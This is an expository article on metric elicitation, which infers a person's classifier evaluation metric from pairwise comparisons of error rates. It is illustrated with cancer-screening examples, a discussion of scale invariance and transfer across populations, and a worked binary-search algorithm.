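# Metric elicitation: recovering a user's evaluation metric from comparison queries

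## The problem of choosing a metric and the comparison query

Metric elicitation is a method for learning how a person trades off different errors of a prediction system. The person sees the error figures of two systems and picks the one she prefers. After a series of choices, an algorithm works out a formula that fits them. Machine learning researchers developed the method for classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, such as patients with and without cancer.

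Suppose a doctor must choose between two cancer classifiers for her clinic, where 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 95 | 80 |
| Cancers missed | 5 | 20 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 720 | 855 |
| False alarms | 180 | 45 |

A misses 15 fewer cancers and B raises 135 fewer false alarms, so A is better only if one missed cancer is worse than nine false alarms. The usual default metric is accuracy, the share of patients a classifier labels correctly, and B scores 93.5% to A's 81.5%. But accuracy counts a missed tumour and a needless biopsy as equally bad. Labelling every patient healthy would score 90%, which is also higher than A. A fixed rule that misses are worse than false alarms would not suit every use either. Koyejo's lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, contrast cancer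 diagnosis, where a miss can mean a death, with predicting reoffending, where a false alarm can keep someone in prison unjustly.

The doctor may be sure that she wants A and still be unable to say whether a missed cancer is as bad as 12 false alarms or 40.

### Confusion matrices, rates and metrics

A classifier h takes what the clinic knows about a patient, X, and returns a predicted class. The theory also allows randomised classifiers, which return a probability for each class. The true class Y is 1 for cancer and 0 for healthy. The confusion matrix is the table of joint probabilities of true class and predicted class. With two classes it has four entries: true positives TP = P(Y=1, h=1), false negatives FN = P(Y=1, h=0), false positives FP = P(Y=0, h=1) and true negatives TN = P(Y=0, h=0). For classifier A these are 0.095, 0.005, 0.180 and 0.720, which are the figures in the table divided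 by 1,000.

Only two of the four are free. Let ζ be the share of patients who have cancer, here 0.1. A classifier either finds a cancer or misses it, so TP + FN = ζ, and in the same way TN + FP = 1 − ζ. No choice of classifier alters ζ. Hence FN = ζ − TP and FP = 1 − ζ − TN, and the pair (TP, TN) fixes the whole table. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, the paper that introduced metric elicitation, use this to simplify any weighted sum of the four entries:

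a₁₁TP + a₀₁FP + a₁₀FN + a₀₀TN = (a₁₁ − a₁₀)TP + (a₀₀ − a₀₁)TN + constant.

The constant is the same for every classifier, so it cancels in any comparison. That leaves the gain from finding a cancer instead of missing it and the gain from clearing a healthy patient instead of giving her a false alarm.

A rate vector gives the same information class by class. Entry i is the share of class i that the classifier labels correctly, P(h(X)=i | Y=i). Classifier A has the rate vector (0.95, 0.80), with the cancer rate first, and B has (0.80, 0.95). *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) uses rates because they extend easily to k classes, with one entry for each.

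A performance metric φ turns a rate vector or a confusion matrix into one number, and by convention higher is better. A linear metric is a weighted sum, such as a × (cancer rate) + b × (healthy rate). Other common metrics, such as the F-measure, are ratios of such sums. In every case φ depends only on error statistics, so two classifiers with equal rates get equal scores even if one is slow or expensive to run. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) later extended one of the algorithms to include monetary costs and delays.

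The feasible set contains every rate vector that some classifier can achieve on the given data. It includes the perfect vector (1, 1) only if the patients' data completely separate the sick from the healthy.

### The query and the task

The literature calls whoever answers the questions the oracle. The oracle may be one expert, a panel, or a simulated judge in an experiment. It may also be a whole population of users, as in an A/B test, where a company gives one classifier to some users and another to others, then uses their behaviour to judge which is better. The 2020 paper leaves open who should be the oracle and lists this among its limitations.

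A pairwise query shows the oracle two rate vectors, r₁ and r₂, and returns

Ω(r₁, r₂; φ) = 1[φ(r₁) > φ(r₂)],

which is 1 if the oracle's metric ranks r₁ higher and 0 if it does not. Since φ depends only on the rates, a question about two classifiers and a question about their rate vectors have the same answer, and the person who runs the elicitation can ask whichever is more convenient.

If the doctor's metric is linear, her preference for A over B means that 0.95a + 0.80b > 0.80a + 0.95b, so this one answer shows that a > b. In terms of patients, she considers one missed cancer worse than nine false alarms. Suppose the learner then asks her to compare A with a classifier C that finds 98 of the 100 cancers and raises 270 false alarms. C finds three more cancers than A but raises 90 more false alarms, or 30 per extra cancer. If she prefers A to C, she considers one missed cancer worse than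 9 false alarms but not as bad as 30.

The oracle has a metric φ that the learner does not know. The learner must use as few pairwise queries as possible to produce an estimate φ̂ such that ‖φ − φ̂‖ < κ, where κ is a small permitted error. For a linear metric, the norm ‖·‖ measures the distance between the true and estimated weights, with both lists scaled to length one, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer. The 2019 paper states the problem twice, first with the exact rates of the whole population and then with rates estimated from a finite sample. It solves the first version and treats the estimation error in the second as noise.

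### Why comparisons, and not weights or ratings

Asking the doctor for her weights would be simpler, and it is a standard option in the study of decisions with several criteria. However, *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) reports that practitioners more often infer the weights from a person's judgements about examples, to save her time and mental effort. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) gives a similar reason, which is that nobody has to supply precise numbers.

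A less obvious problem with weights is that their meaning depends on the formula. Suppose the doctor says that cancer should count nine times as much. If the weights multiply numbers of patients, she rates A and B equally. If they multiply rates, she strongly prefers A, because among 1,000 patients one percentage point of the cancer rate is one patient and one point of the healthy rate is nine. Choosing directly between A and B avoids this ambiguity. Comparisons can also show that the formula itself is wrong, which writing down weights cannot do. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) turns each answer into an inequality that the weights must satisfy. If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, no weighted sum fits that person's judgements.

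The examples used to infer weights are often few and not chosen to be informative, and many different sets of weights fit them, as *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* points out. Metric elicitation addresses this by letting the learner choose each pair that the user compares.

Ratings are a more serious alternative to comparisons. If the doctor could score rate vectors exactly, three well-chosen scores would be enough to solve for a two-class linear metric, including its constant term, whereas a comparison yields only one bit. The 2019 paper still argues for comparisons, on the ground that people are often inaccurate when they judge quality in absolute terms.

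There is decent evidence that people often make fewer errors when they compare items than when they score them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others only said which of two numbers was larger. The researchers converted the numerical answers into orderings so that they could count errors in both. Comparisons had the lower error rate and took less time in all seven tasks. For city distances, the error rate was 17% for comparisons and 46% for scores, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. Rating advertising taglines has no correct answer, so the researchers counted disagreements instead, and the rates were close, at 29% for comparisons and 31% for scores. Each comparison carries less information than a score,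 so comparisons are better only when their noise is low enough. Shah and colleagues advise first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

Experts show a similar pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Rankings from the lawyers' comparisons had a mean correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with only 0.150 for rankings from their scores on a checklist of criteria. The comparisons also took less than half the time. For single judgements the advantage was much smaller (0.669 against 0.542), and a better checklist might have done better. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings by comparing them and by rating them. The experts agreed more when comparing (0.795 against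 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the comparisons gave only an order in arbitrary units, and the researchers needed the ratings to place the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5. Arbitrary units matter less here, since a metric can rank classifiers correctly whatever its units.

However, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that simple ratings can be cheaper and easier to give, and that comparisons are most useful once the strong candidates are known. The people in these studies also all judged things such as texts, pictures and distances, so user studies are still needed to test whether a doctor can judge between two rate vectors.

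### Why only achievable rate vectors

The learner may show the oracle only vectors from the feasible set. In *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, a doctoral thesis that brings the early work together, Hiranandani (2021) explains that this restriction is meant to produce methods that work equally well on rates and on actual classifiers. A company could not run an A/B test on a vector outside the feasible set, because no classifier corresponds to it.

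The restriction makes the problem harder because the learner has to know something about the shape of the feasible set, which depends on the data. Real problems fall between two extremes. If the patients' data are unrelated to cancer, the only achievable rate vectors lie on the straight line from (1, 0), where the classifier calls everyone sick, to (0, 1), where it calls everyone healthy. If the data separate the classes completely, every rate vector in the square is achievable.

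Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*. To learn how people weigh the results of a policy for allocating donor hearts, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity, they use queries that compare hypothetical profiles of results that current policies may be unable to produce. They did not want the questions to depend on what is feasible, which changes with donor supply and clinical practice. As a result, people must judge situations that may never arise, and a field trial could not present the comparison for them. Zilberstein and colleagues object to asking which of two patients should get a heart, since that confuses the means with the end. A metric query likewise concerns a classifier's whole record and never a single patient.

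### Where the framework comes from

Gaurush Hiranandani, Shant Boodaghians, Ruta Mehta and Oluwasanmi Koyejo of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign presented the framework in April 2019 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. They noticed that companies hire teams of statisticians and economists to monitor many metrics, while research gave little guidance on how to choose one. Their paper covers classification with two classes, using metrics that are either linear or a ratio of two linear functions. Extensions to many classes, fairness between groups and quadratic metrics followed within two years.

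Metric elicitation builds on revealed preference in economics and on cost-sensitive learning. Revealed preference, which began with Paul Samuelson in 1938, infers what consumers want from what they buy at given prices. Classifiers have no posted prices and are not bought in bundles, so Hiranandani and colleagues could not take over the economists' methods, and they use pairwise queries in place of purchases. In cost-sensitive learning, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a table of the costs of each kind of error and shows that the best prediction is the class with the lowest expected cost. Under this rule, a doctor who considers one missed cancer as bad as nine false alarms would raise the alarm whenever the probability of cancer is above one in ten. Elkan's rule needs the costs as an input, and metric elicitation is a way to get them.

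### Ranking a list, or finding the best option

Ranking methods also use pairwise comparisons, but they aim to order a finite list of items. There are infinitely many possible rate vectors, and Hiranandani and colleagues observe that ranking methods that choose their own questions generally need a finite list. Once a metric is known, it can rank any list of classifiers, including ones that nobody has trained yet, and engineers can train a new classifier to maximise it.

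Other methods look only for the best option. Calvo Pascual (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, seeks it with fewer judgements, and such a method can stop as soon as one option is safely ahead. But knowing which option wins may reveal little about the weights. A doctor who equates a missed cancer with 12 false alarms and one who equates it with 40 both choose A over B. If C is also offered, the first still chooses A but the second chooses C. The 2019 algorithm does recover the metric by searching for the oracle's favourite, because it searches the whole curved edge of the feasible set. Under mild assumptions about the data, each point on that edge, apart from two corners, is the favourite for only one ratio of the weights.

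## Why comparisons reveal the direction of a metric but not its scale

Comparisons can reveal at most the ratio of a linear metric's weights. Suppose a hospital manager judges the clinic's classifiers by 2 × (cancer rate) + 8 × (healthy rate). Classifier A, with rates (0.95, 0.80), scores 8.3. Classifier B, with rates (0.80, 0.95), scores 9.2, so she picks B. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the scores would be 0.83 and 0.92, and she would still pick B. The two sets of weights rank every pair of classifiers the same way, so no comparison can distinguish them.

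The proof takes two lines. Write ⟨a, r⟩ for the weighted sum of the rates in r with the weights in a. For any positive number c and any constant d,

(⟨ca, r₁⟩ + d) − (⟨ca, r₂⟩ + d) = c⟨a, r₁ − r₂⟩,

and the right-hand side is positive exactly when ⟨a, r₁ − r₂⟩ is positive.

The oracle prefers r₁ whenever the difference in scores is positive, so for any c > 0 the weights a and ca produce the same answer to every query, a property called scale invariance. The constant d cancels from the difference, so subtracting 4 points for each missed cancer and 1 for each false alarm gives the same ranking as adding 4 points for each cancer found and 1 for each healthy patient cleared.

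A negative c changes the sign of the difference and so reverses every answer except a tie. With weights of −2 and −8, A scores −8.3 and B scores −9.2, so A wins. Comparisons therefore distinguish a from −a.

Comparisons can determine everything about the weights except their scale. Suppose a and b are two lists of weights, each scaled to length one, that point in different directions. Then ⟨a, a − b⟩ = 1 − ⟨a, b⟩ is positive and ⟨b, a − b⟩ = ⟨a, b⟩ − 1 is negative. If r₁ lies a small step from r₂ in the direction a − b, an oracle with weights a prefers r₁ and an oracle with weights b prefers r₂. So some query can distinguish a from b, provided the feasible set has room for a step in that direction.

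The achievable rate vectors usually vary in enough directions for comparisons to reveal the direction of the metric. But if the data carry no information about whether a patient has cancer, all the achievable rate vectors lie on one line, and any two of them differ by a multiple of (1, −1). The answers then show only which weight is larger. Hiranandani and colleagues exclude this case in their work on quadratic metrics by assuming that the data carry some signal about the classes. Under that assumption, the set of achievable rate vectors contains a small ball around the rates of random guessing, so the rates can vary in every direction from that point.

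### Other metrics with the same ranking

Scaling and shifting are special cases of applying a strictly increasing function g, meaning one where a larger input always gives a larger output. For any such g, φ(r₁) > φ(r₂) exactly when g(φ(r₁)) > g(φ(r₂)), so φ and g(φ) rank all classifiers alike. Two metrics related in this way are ordinally equivalent. For example, squaring the manager's 0.83 and 0.92 gives about 0.69 and 0.85, and B still scores higher. Without an assumption about the metric's form, comparisons can recover only an ordering of the rate vectors.

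Assuming that the metric is linear restricts the ordering, because the trade-off between the two rates must be the same everywhere. The manager must accept a loss of up to four points of the cancer rate for a gain of one point of the healthy rate, whether the classifier now finds 95% of cancers or 60%. Her answers could contradict this. The assumption also selects the weighted sum from all the formulas that give the same ordering. Comparisons cannot test that choice, because the square of the weighted sum fits her answers equally well. We therefore cannot conclude from the scores alone that one improvement is twice as valuable to her as another.

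Questions about gambles could distinguish between the formulas. Suppose three classifiers score 0.60, 0.80 and 0.99, and the manager can either take the middle one or toss a coin once to decide which of the other two the clinic will use. The gamble has an average score of 0.795, so if she maximises the expected score, she takes the sure 0.80. If she maximises the expected square of the score, she gambles, because the average square is 0.67 and the sure option gives 0.64. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that for reward functions, which score the behaviour of a learning agent, error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the scores. Choices between lotteries determine the scores up to a positive multiple and an added constant, so even gambles leave the scale undetermined. Metric elicitation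 does not use gambles, and its randomised classifiers cannot replace them, because they draw a prediction separately for each patient and so each has its own rate vector.

"Scale invariance" has a different meaning in research on tables of pairwise judgements. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (2026) explains that it requires a ranking not to depend on the number chosen to represent a win.

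### Two claims about scale

Papers on metric elicitation often combine the claim that error-free comparisons cannot reveal a metric's scale with the claim that nobody needs the scale to pick the best classifier. These claims are better kept apart. Hiranandani and colleagues write that a metric's scale "does not affect the learning problem", and then call it a drawback that their procedure finds only the direction of the weights. These remarks are consistent because the first is about choosing a classifier and the second is about a later step in which they have to combine several estimated directions.

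The two-class case shows why the choice of a classifier does not need the scale. Let the metric be m₁₁TP + m₀₀TN, with positive weights, and take a patient whose probability of cancer is η. Raising the alarm adds m₁₁η to the score on average, and clearing the patient adds m₀₀(1 − η). The alarm is the better choice when

η ≥ m₀₀ / (m₁₁ + m₀₀),

which is the threshold that Hiranandani and colleagues derive in their two-class paper. Multiplying both weights by c multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by c, so the threshold stays where it was. Weights of 4 and 1 and weights of 800 and 200 both put it at 20%.

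Skalse and colleagues ask which functions fit a source of data equally well, and separately which differences between functions do not affect an application's result. The data are sufficient for an application if any two functions that fit them equally well lead to the same result. Comparisons are therefore sufficient for ranking a list of classifiers or training a new one to maximise the metric. They may not be sufficient for applications that use the size of a score and not just its rank.

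### Conventions that fix the scale

The answers don't determine the scale of the weights, so researchers set it by convention. One convention is to divide the weights by the sum of their absolute values, which turns (2, 8) into (0.2, 0.8). Another is to scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1. Here that means dividing by √(2² + 8²), or about 8.25, which gives (0.24, 0.97). In both cases the second weight is still four times the first.

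Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) use both conventions in *Multiclass Performance Metric Elicitation*, choosing whichever made each algorithm simpler to present. The absolute values of the weights sum to 1 for metrics that depend only on correct predictions, and the squares of the weights sum to 1 for metrics with a weight for each type of error. With squares, a two-class metric is a point on a circle, described by a single angle (about 76° for the manager). With absolute values and positive weights, a single number between 0 and 1 describes it. In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) write the metric as a₀TN + (1 − a₀)TP, and by the formula above a₀ is also the threshold for raising the alarm.

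The convention matters when comparing published numbers, because a weight of 0.2 in one paper and 0.24 in another may describe the same metric. It also changes error bounds. Zilberstein and colleagues note that an estimate with error ε under one convention yields an estimate with error ε√d under the other, where d is the number of weights. With the six objectives in their heart transplant study, an error of 0.05 could become 0.12.

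The margin in the usual model of feedback noise also has meaning only once the scale is fixed. In this model, the oracle may answer wrongly when two scores differ by less than the margin. The manager's scores for A and B differ by 0.9 with weights (2, 8) and by 0.09 with (0.2, 0.8). If the margin is 0.1, she may answer this query wrongly in the second case but not in the first.

### When the scale matters

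Suppose B's licence is more expensive, so the hospital subtracts 0.5 from B's score. B still wins 8.7 to 8.3 with weights (2, 8), but loses 0.42 to 0.83 with weights (0.2, 0.8). The manager's answers about error rates fit both sets of weights, so the hospital cannot tell from them whether B is worth the money.

She has to answer questions in which the price varies as well. Bhateja and colleagues add each cost or benefit to the metric alongside the class accuracies and search for its weight relative to the accuracy on the first class. The exchange rate between accuracy and money becomes part of the direction, so comparisons can reveal it. The overall scale is still unknown, but it is no longer needed to weigh accuracy against money. In simulations with error-free answers, the method used 120 queries for two classes and two costs or rewards, and 200 for three of each, which is 40 for every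 ratio it had to find. The method relies on a trade-off between cost and accuracy, because if the cheapest classifiers were also the most accurate, no query would force a choice between the two. Bhateja and colleagues assume this trade-off exists, and in their simulations they drew it as a quarter of an ellipse so that every possible exchange rate occurred somewhere on the curve.

Adding a penalty or a second metric raises the same problem. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) normalises an error metric and a fairness penalty separately before eliciting the trade-off between them, so the resulting trade-off value is meaningful only relative to those normalisations.

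Comparing people is harder, because more queries of this kind cannot help. If one doctor equates a missed cancer with 4 false alarms and another equates it with 12, their answers show how their priorities differ, but not whether one of them cares ten times as much about both errors. Any average of their weights depends on an assumption about this. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights of 26 people on these objectives, after scaling each person's weights to sum to 1. The largest average weight, 0.37, was on years of life gained, and the smallest, 0.04, was on the distance a heart travels. They defend the mean partly because it maximises total welfare. That is true if everyone's weights should have the same sum, which is a reasonable rule of fairness but not one they could learn from the answers.

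The convention can change the average of several people's weights. Suppose one person gives the cancer rate and the healthy rate equal weight, and another cares only about the cancer rate. If each person's weights sum to 1, the average is (0.75, 0.25), a ratio of 3 to 1. If the squares sum to 1, the ratio is about 2.4 to 1. The two conventions can therefore lead to different choices for a group, even though they are interchangeable for a single person.

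### The direction depends on what the weights multiply

So far the manager's weights have multiplied conditional rates. The 2019 papers, one on two-class problems and one on multiclass problems, instead apply the weights to joint probabilities, which are shares of all patients. To convert between them, let ζ be the share of patients with cancer. Then TP = ζ × (cancer rate) and TN = (1 − ζ) × (healthy rate).

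Suppose a radiologist has weights (0.8, 0.2) on TP and TN, so she considers one missed cancer as bad as four false alarms. At the clinic, where 10% of patients have cancer, her weight on the true positive rate is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and her weight on the true negative rate is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Dividing both by their sum gives about (0.31, 0.69). Both pairs of weights rank every classifier at this clinic in the same order, but a reader who saw only the second pair might think she worries more about false alarms than about missed cancers. The manager's weights of (0.2, 0.8) on the rates are just as easy to misread, since they mean that she considers one missed cancer as bad as 2.25 false alarms.

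In general, the ratio of the two rate weights is the ratio of the costs per patient times ζ/(1 − ζ). For the radiologist this is 4 × 1/9, or 4/9. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) make the same point about training classifiers. The problem stays the same when class shares and error costs change, as long as the ratio of their products does not. With more than two classes, each weight on a correct prediction is multiplied by the share of its class.

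People answering the queries may think in counts or in rates. Ali and colleagues displayed each confusion matrix as numbers out of 100 patients, and some participants said it would help to see the true positive rate too. Zilberstein and colleagues designed a screen that showed both, such as a waiting-list survival rate of 53.5% alongside 2,324 deaths a year. Their algorithm rescaled every objective to run from 0 to 1 and attached the weights to the rates. This rescaling also affects the direction. If they had measured distance against a range twice as wide, its weight would have doubled relative to the others, even though the participants' preferences were the same.

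### Carrying a metric to another dataset

This bears on a claim in Hiranandani and colleagues' fairness paper, where the weights are on conditional rates. They write that a metric learned on one dataset can be applied to other datasets and applications, as long as the expert believes the context and the trade-offs are the same. They say this is because the elicitation procedure does not depend on the population. It needs only a ball of rate vectors that classifiers can achieve for every group.

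The claim holds when the patients stay the same and only the model changes. The share of patients with cancer is then fixed, so weights on rates and weights on patients remain equivalent. An engineer can elicit a metric with a simple model and use it to train or test a complex one, a use that Hiranandani and colleagues stress.

In a new population, the learner can ask the same questions about rates, but the oracle may answer them differently. The table shows the radiologist's metric at the clinic, at a screening programme where 1% of people have cancer, and at a referral centre where half do.

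| Share with cancer | Rate weights if a missed cancer stays as bad as 4 false alarms | False alarms as bad as one missed cancer if the rate weights stay at (0.31, 0.69) | Alarm threshold if the rate weights stay at (0.31, 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | (0.04, 0.96) | 44 | 2% |
| 10% | (0.31, 0.69) | 4 | 20% |
| 50% | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.44 | 69% |

If the rate weights stay the same at the referral centre, the metric penalises one false alarm more than two missed cancers, and the best classifier raises an alarm only when the probability of cancer is at least 69%. If A and B also keep their rates there, then among 1,000 patients A misses 75 fewer cancers than B, and B raises 75 fewer false alarms than A. The radiologist, who considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a false alarm, would choose A, but the metric carried over from the clinic ranks B higher.

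No query at the clinic could have revealed this problem, because weights of (0.8, 0.2) on patients and (0.31, 0.69) on rates give identical answers there. Requiring the trade-offs to be the same doesn't settle which weights to use, since the trade-offs could be between patients or between percentage points. Skalse and colleagues found a more severe version of this problem with reward functions. When a new environment responds differently to an agent's actions, many sources of data provide no guarantee about the learned reward in the situations that changed. They suggest collecting data from several environments. Here, one extra query asking the radiologist to choose between A and B for the referral centre would distinguish the two readings.

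Both readings can be reasonable. Someone who believes that every innocent defendant is owed the same protection from a false alarm, however many defendants are guilty, may want to keep the rate weights. Harms that add up across people, such as missed cancers, are a reason to keep the weights per patient fixed instead. The metric can then still be used on the new dataset once its weights are converted. If the share of patients with cancer changes from ζ to ζ′, the conversion multiplies the cancer weight by ζ′/ζ and the healthy weight by (1 − ζ′)/(1 − ζ), then normalises the results again. Moving from the clinic to the referral centre changes the weights from (0.31, 0.69) to (0.80, 0.20).

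The conversion requires the new share of cancer patients, which a hospital may not know. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) keeps the class balance separate from the harm from each type of error, and averages the cost-sensitive score over a range of plausible balances. An elicited metric could be averaged in the same way if the share of cancer patients in the original data were recorded with it. However, the harm per patient may also differ between places. A missed cancer does less harm in a programme that scans everyone again after six months than in one with no follow-up, and only new queries can measure that difference.

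## Finding a two-class metric by binary search

The 2019 algorithm finds the oracle's favourite classifier by binary search along the boundary of the feasible set. The search works because of the set's shape.

### The shape of the feasible set

Each classifier is a point in the plane, with TP on the horizontal axis and TN on the vertical. All the points lie in a rectangle of width ζ and height 1 − ζ, because no classifier can find more cancers or clear more healthy patients than there are. At the clinic, the rectangle is 0.1 wide and 0.9 high. Two corners are always achievable, (ζ, 0) by raising the alarm for everyone and (0, 1 − ζ) by clearing everyone.

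Hiranandani and colleagues show that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The clinic could reach any point on the line between two classifiers by tossing a weighted coin for each patient to decide which one to use. The set is also symmetric under a half turn about the centre of the rectangle, because reversing every prediction of a classifier at (TP, TN) gives one at (ζ − TP, 1 − ζ − TN).

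The upper edge of the set runs from one of these corners to the other and contains the best classifiers. Suppose the clinic can raise only 275 alarms per 1,000 patients, as classifier A does. Each additional cancer among those 275 patients means one fewer false alarm, so TP and TN rise together. The best policy is therefore to raise the alarm for the 275 patients most likely to have cancer. Let η(x) be the probability that a patient with data x has cancer. For any number of alarms, the best classifier raises the alarm when η(x) is at least some threshold t, and varying t from 0 to 1 traces the whole upper edge. The lower edge contains the worst classifiers, which raise the alarm when η(x) is below a threshold.

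The search needs an upper edge with no straight pieces and no corners except at its two ends. Hiranandani and colleagues therefore assume that the share of patients with η(X) ≥ t falls continuously and strictly as t rises. If many patients had exactly a 30% chance of cancer, moving the threshold past 30% would reclassify them all at once. Classifying those patients by coin toss would fill the jump with a straight segment, and an oracle whose best threshold was 30% would be indifferent between all the points on it. If instead no patient had a probability between 30% and 40%, every threshold in that range would give the same classifier. It would sit at a corner, and oracles with quite different weights would prefer it.

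### From the favourite classifier to the weights

Moving along the upper edge leads to the best threshold from the previous section, m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀), and also shows why a binary search works. Let f(t) be the density of patients whose probability of cancer is t. If the threshold rises slightly past t, these patients lose their alarm. A share t of them have cancer, so TP falls in proportion to t f(t), and the rest are healthy, so TN rises in proportion to (1 − t) f(t). The score therefore changes at the rate

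m₀₀(1 − t) f(t) − m₁₁ t f(t) = f(t) [m₀₀ − (m₁₁ + m₀₀) t].

This is positive when t is below m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀) and negative when t is above it. The score rises to a single peak and then falls, so if two classifiers are on the same side of the peak, the oracle always prefers the one closer to it.

The calculation also gives the slope of the edge. At threshold t, accepting one more missed cancer avoids (1 − t)/t false alarms, which is four at t = 0.2 and one at t = 0.5. The oracle's favourite classifier is the one where this exchange rate equals her own, m₁₁/m₀₀. The radiologist's exchange rate is four, so her favourite has threshold 0.2. A learner who knows only her favourite classifier can infer the ratio of 4 to 1 from its threshold.

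### The algorithm

The search runs over the angle θ of the weights, which are (cos θ, sin θ) when their squares sum to 1. At θ = 0 only cancers found count, and at θ = 90° only healthy patients cleared. Each angle has its own best threshold, sin θ/(sin θ + cos θ), and so its own point on the upper edge. Koyejo describes this in lecture slides as unrolling the boundary, which turns a search in the plane into a search along a line. The steps, as Hiranandani sets them out in the thesis, are these:

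1. Start with the interval from 0° to 90°.
2. Divide it into four equal parts. This gives five angles, counting the two ends, and a classifier for each.
3. Ask the oracle to compare each classifier with the next one, which takes four comparisons.
4. Keep half of the interval. If the first or second classifier came out best, keep the left half. If the third did, keep the middle half, from the second angle to the fourth. Otherwise keep the right half.
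5. Repeat from step 2 until the interval is no wider than the tolerance ε, then return the middle angle of the last round.

The five classifiers differ only in the threshold they apply to the same probability η(x), so the learner estimates η once and doesn't retrain a model between questions.

The oracle may rank a classifier below both of its neighbours, which cannot happen if the scores have a single peak. The algorithm then assumes that the scores rise from left to right across the three. Even a perfectly consistent oracle can give such answers, because an edge estimated from a finite sample has small steps.

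### A worked search

To test the algorithm, Hiranandani and colleagues used a synthetic population in which a single feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and

η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(5x)).

A case at x = −1 is positive with probability 99.3%, a case at x = 1 with probability 0.7%, and half of all cases are positive. Integrating over the cases on each side of the threshold gives the upper edge exactly:

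TP = 0.5007 + 0.1 ln(1 − t), TN = 0.5007 + 0.1 ln t,

for thresholds between 0.0067 and 0.9933. Beyond those limits the classifier treats everyone alike.

Suppose the oracle is the radiologist, who puts weights of 0.8 on TP and 0.2 on TN. Her favourite threshold of 0.2 gives (TP, TN) of about (0.478, 0.340) and a score of 0.451. The threshold of 0.5, which maximises accuracy, gives (0.431, 0.431) and a score of 0.431. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 would miss 47 more cancers per 1,000 patients and avoid 92 false alarms. That is about two false alarms avoided for each additional missed cancer, and she wants at least four.

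The learner has none of this information and starts with the angles 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°. Their thresholds are 0, 0.29, 0.5, 0.71 and 1, and the radiologist's scores for them are 0.400, 0.448, 0.431, 0.396 and 0.100. The learner receives only her four choices, which show that she prefers the second classifier to both of its neighbours and that her scores fall from there on. The peak must lie between the first angle and the third, so the learner keeps the interval from 0° to 45°. This means that she considers a missed cancer at least as bad as a false alarm. The remaining rounds go as follows.

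| Round | Interval searched | Best of the five angles | False alarms as bad as one missed cancer, after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° to 90° | 22.5° | 1 or more |
| 2 | 0° to 45° | 11.3° | 2.4 or more |
| 3 | 0° to 22.5° | 16.9° | 2.4 to 5.0 |
| 4 | 11.3° to 22.5° | 14.1° | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| 5 | 11.3° to 16.9° | 14.1° | 3.6 to 4.5 |
| 6 | 12.7° to 15.5° | 14.1° | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| 7 | 13.4° to 14.8° | 14.1° | 3.9 to 4.1 |

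After seven halvings the interval is 0.012 radians wide, which is below the tolerance of 0.02, so the search stops, having used 28 comparisons. It returns an angle of 14.06°; the true angle is 14.04°. The recovered weights, scaled to sum to 1, are (0.7997, 0.2003). The result is more accurate than the tolerance guarantees because the true angle happens to be close to one that the algorithm tested.

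The questions get harder as the search goes on. In the last round, the radiologist chooses between two neighbouring classifiers, one of which finds about 5 more cancers per 10,000 patients but raises about 21 more false alarms. She considers finding one more cancer worth four false alarms, so the two classifiers are almost tied. A person might well choose the wrong one, although a simulated oracle still answers correctly.

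### How many comparisons the search needs

Each round uses four comparisons and halves an interval that starts π/2 radians wide, so reaching a tolerance of ε takes O(log 1/ε) comparisons. A tolerance ten times smaller takes about 13 more. If the oracle makes no errors, Hiranandani and colleagues prove that each recovered weight is within √2 ε of the true one, which is 0.028 at a tolerance of 0.02.

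They also prove that the number of comparisons any algorithm needs must grow at least logarithmically in 1/ε. Their proof divides the angles into bins of width ε and uses a standard result on finding the peak of a single-peaked list by comparisons. A simple counting argument also gives a logarithmic bound. For example, a quarter circle contains 79 bins of width 0.02, and n binary answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases, so any method needs at least seven comparisons.

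The algorithm uses four times that minimum, and much of the difference comes from making weaker assumptions about the metric. If the answers are consistent with a single peak, the first and last comparisons in each round never affect which half the algorithm keeps, so 14 comparisons would be enough. If the learner also knew that the metric was linear, one well-chosen comparison per round would be enough. For example, the radiologist's preference for threshold 0.2 over 0.5 would show that she considers a missed cancer worse than 1.95 false alarms. This inference assumes that her exchange rate between the two errors is the same everywhere, whereas the four-comparison search requires only a single peak.

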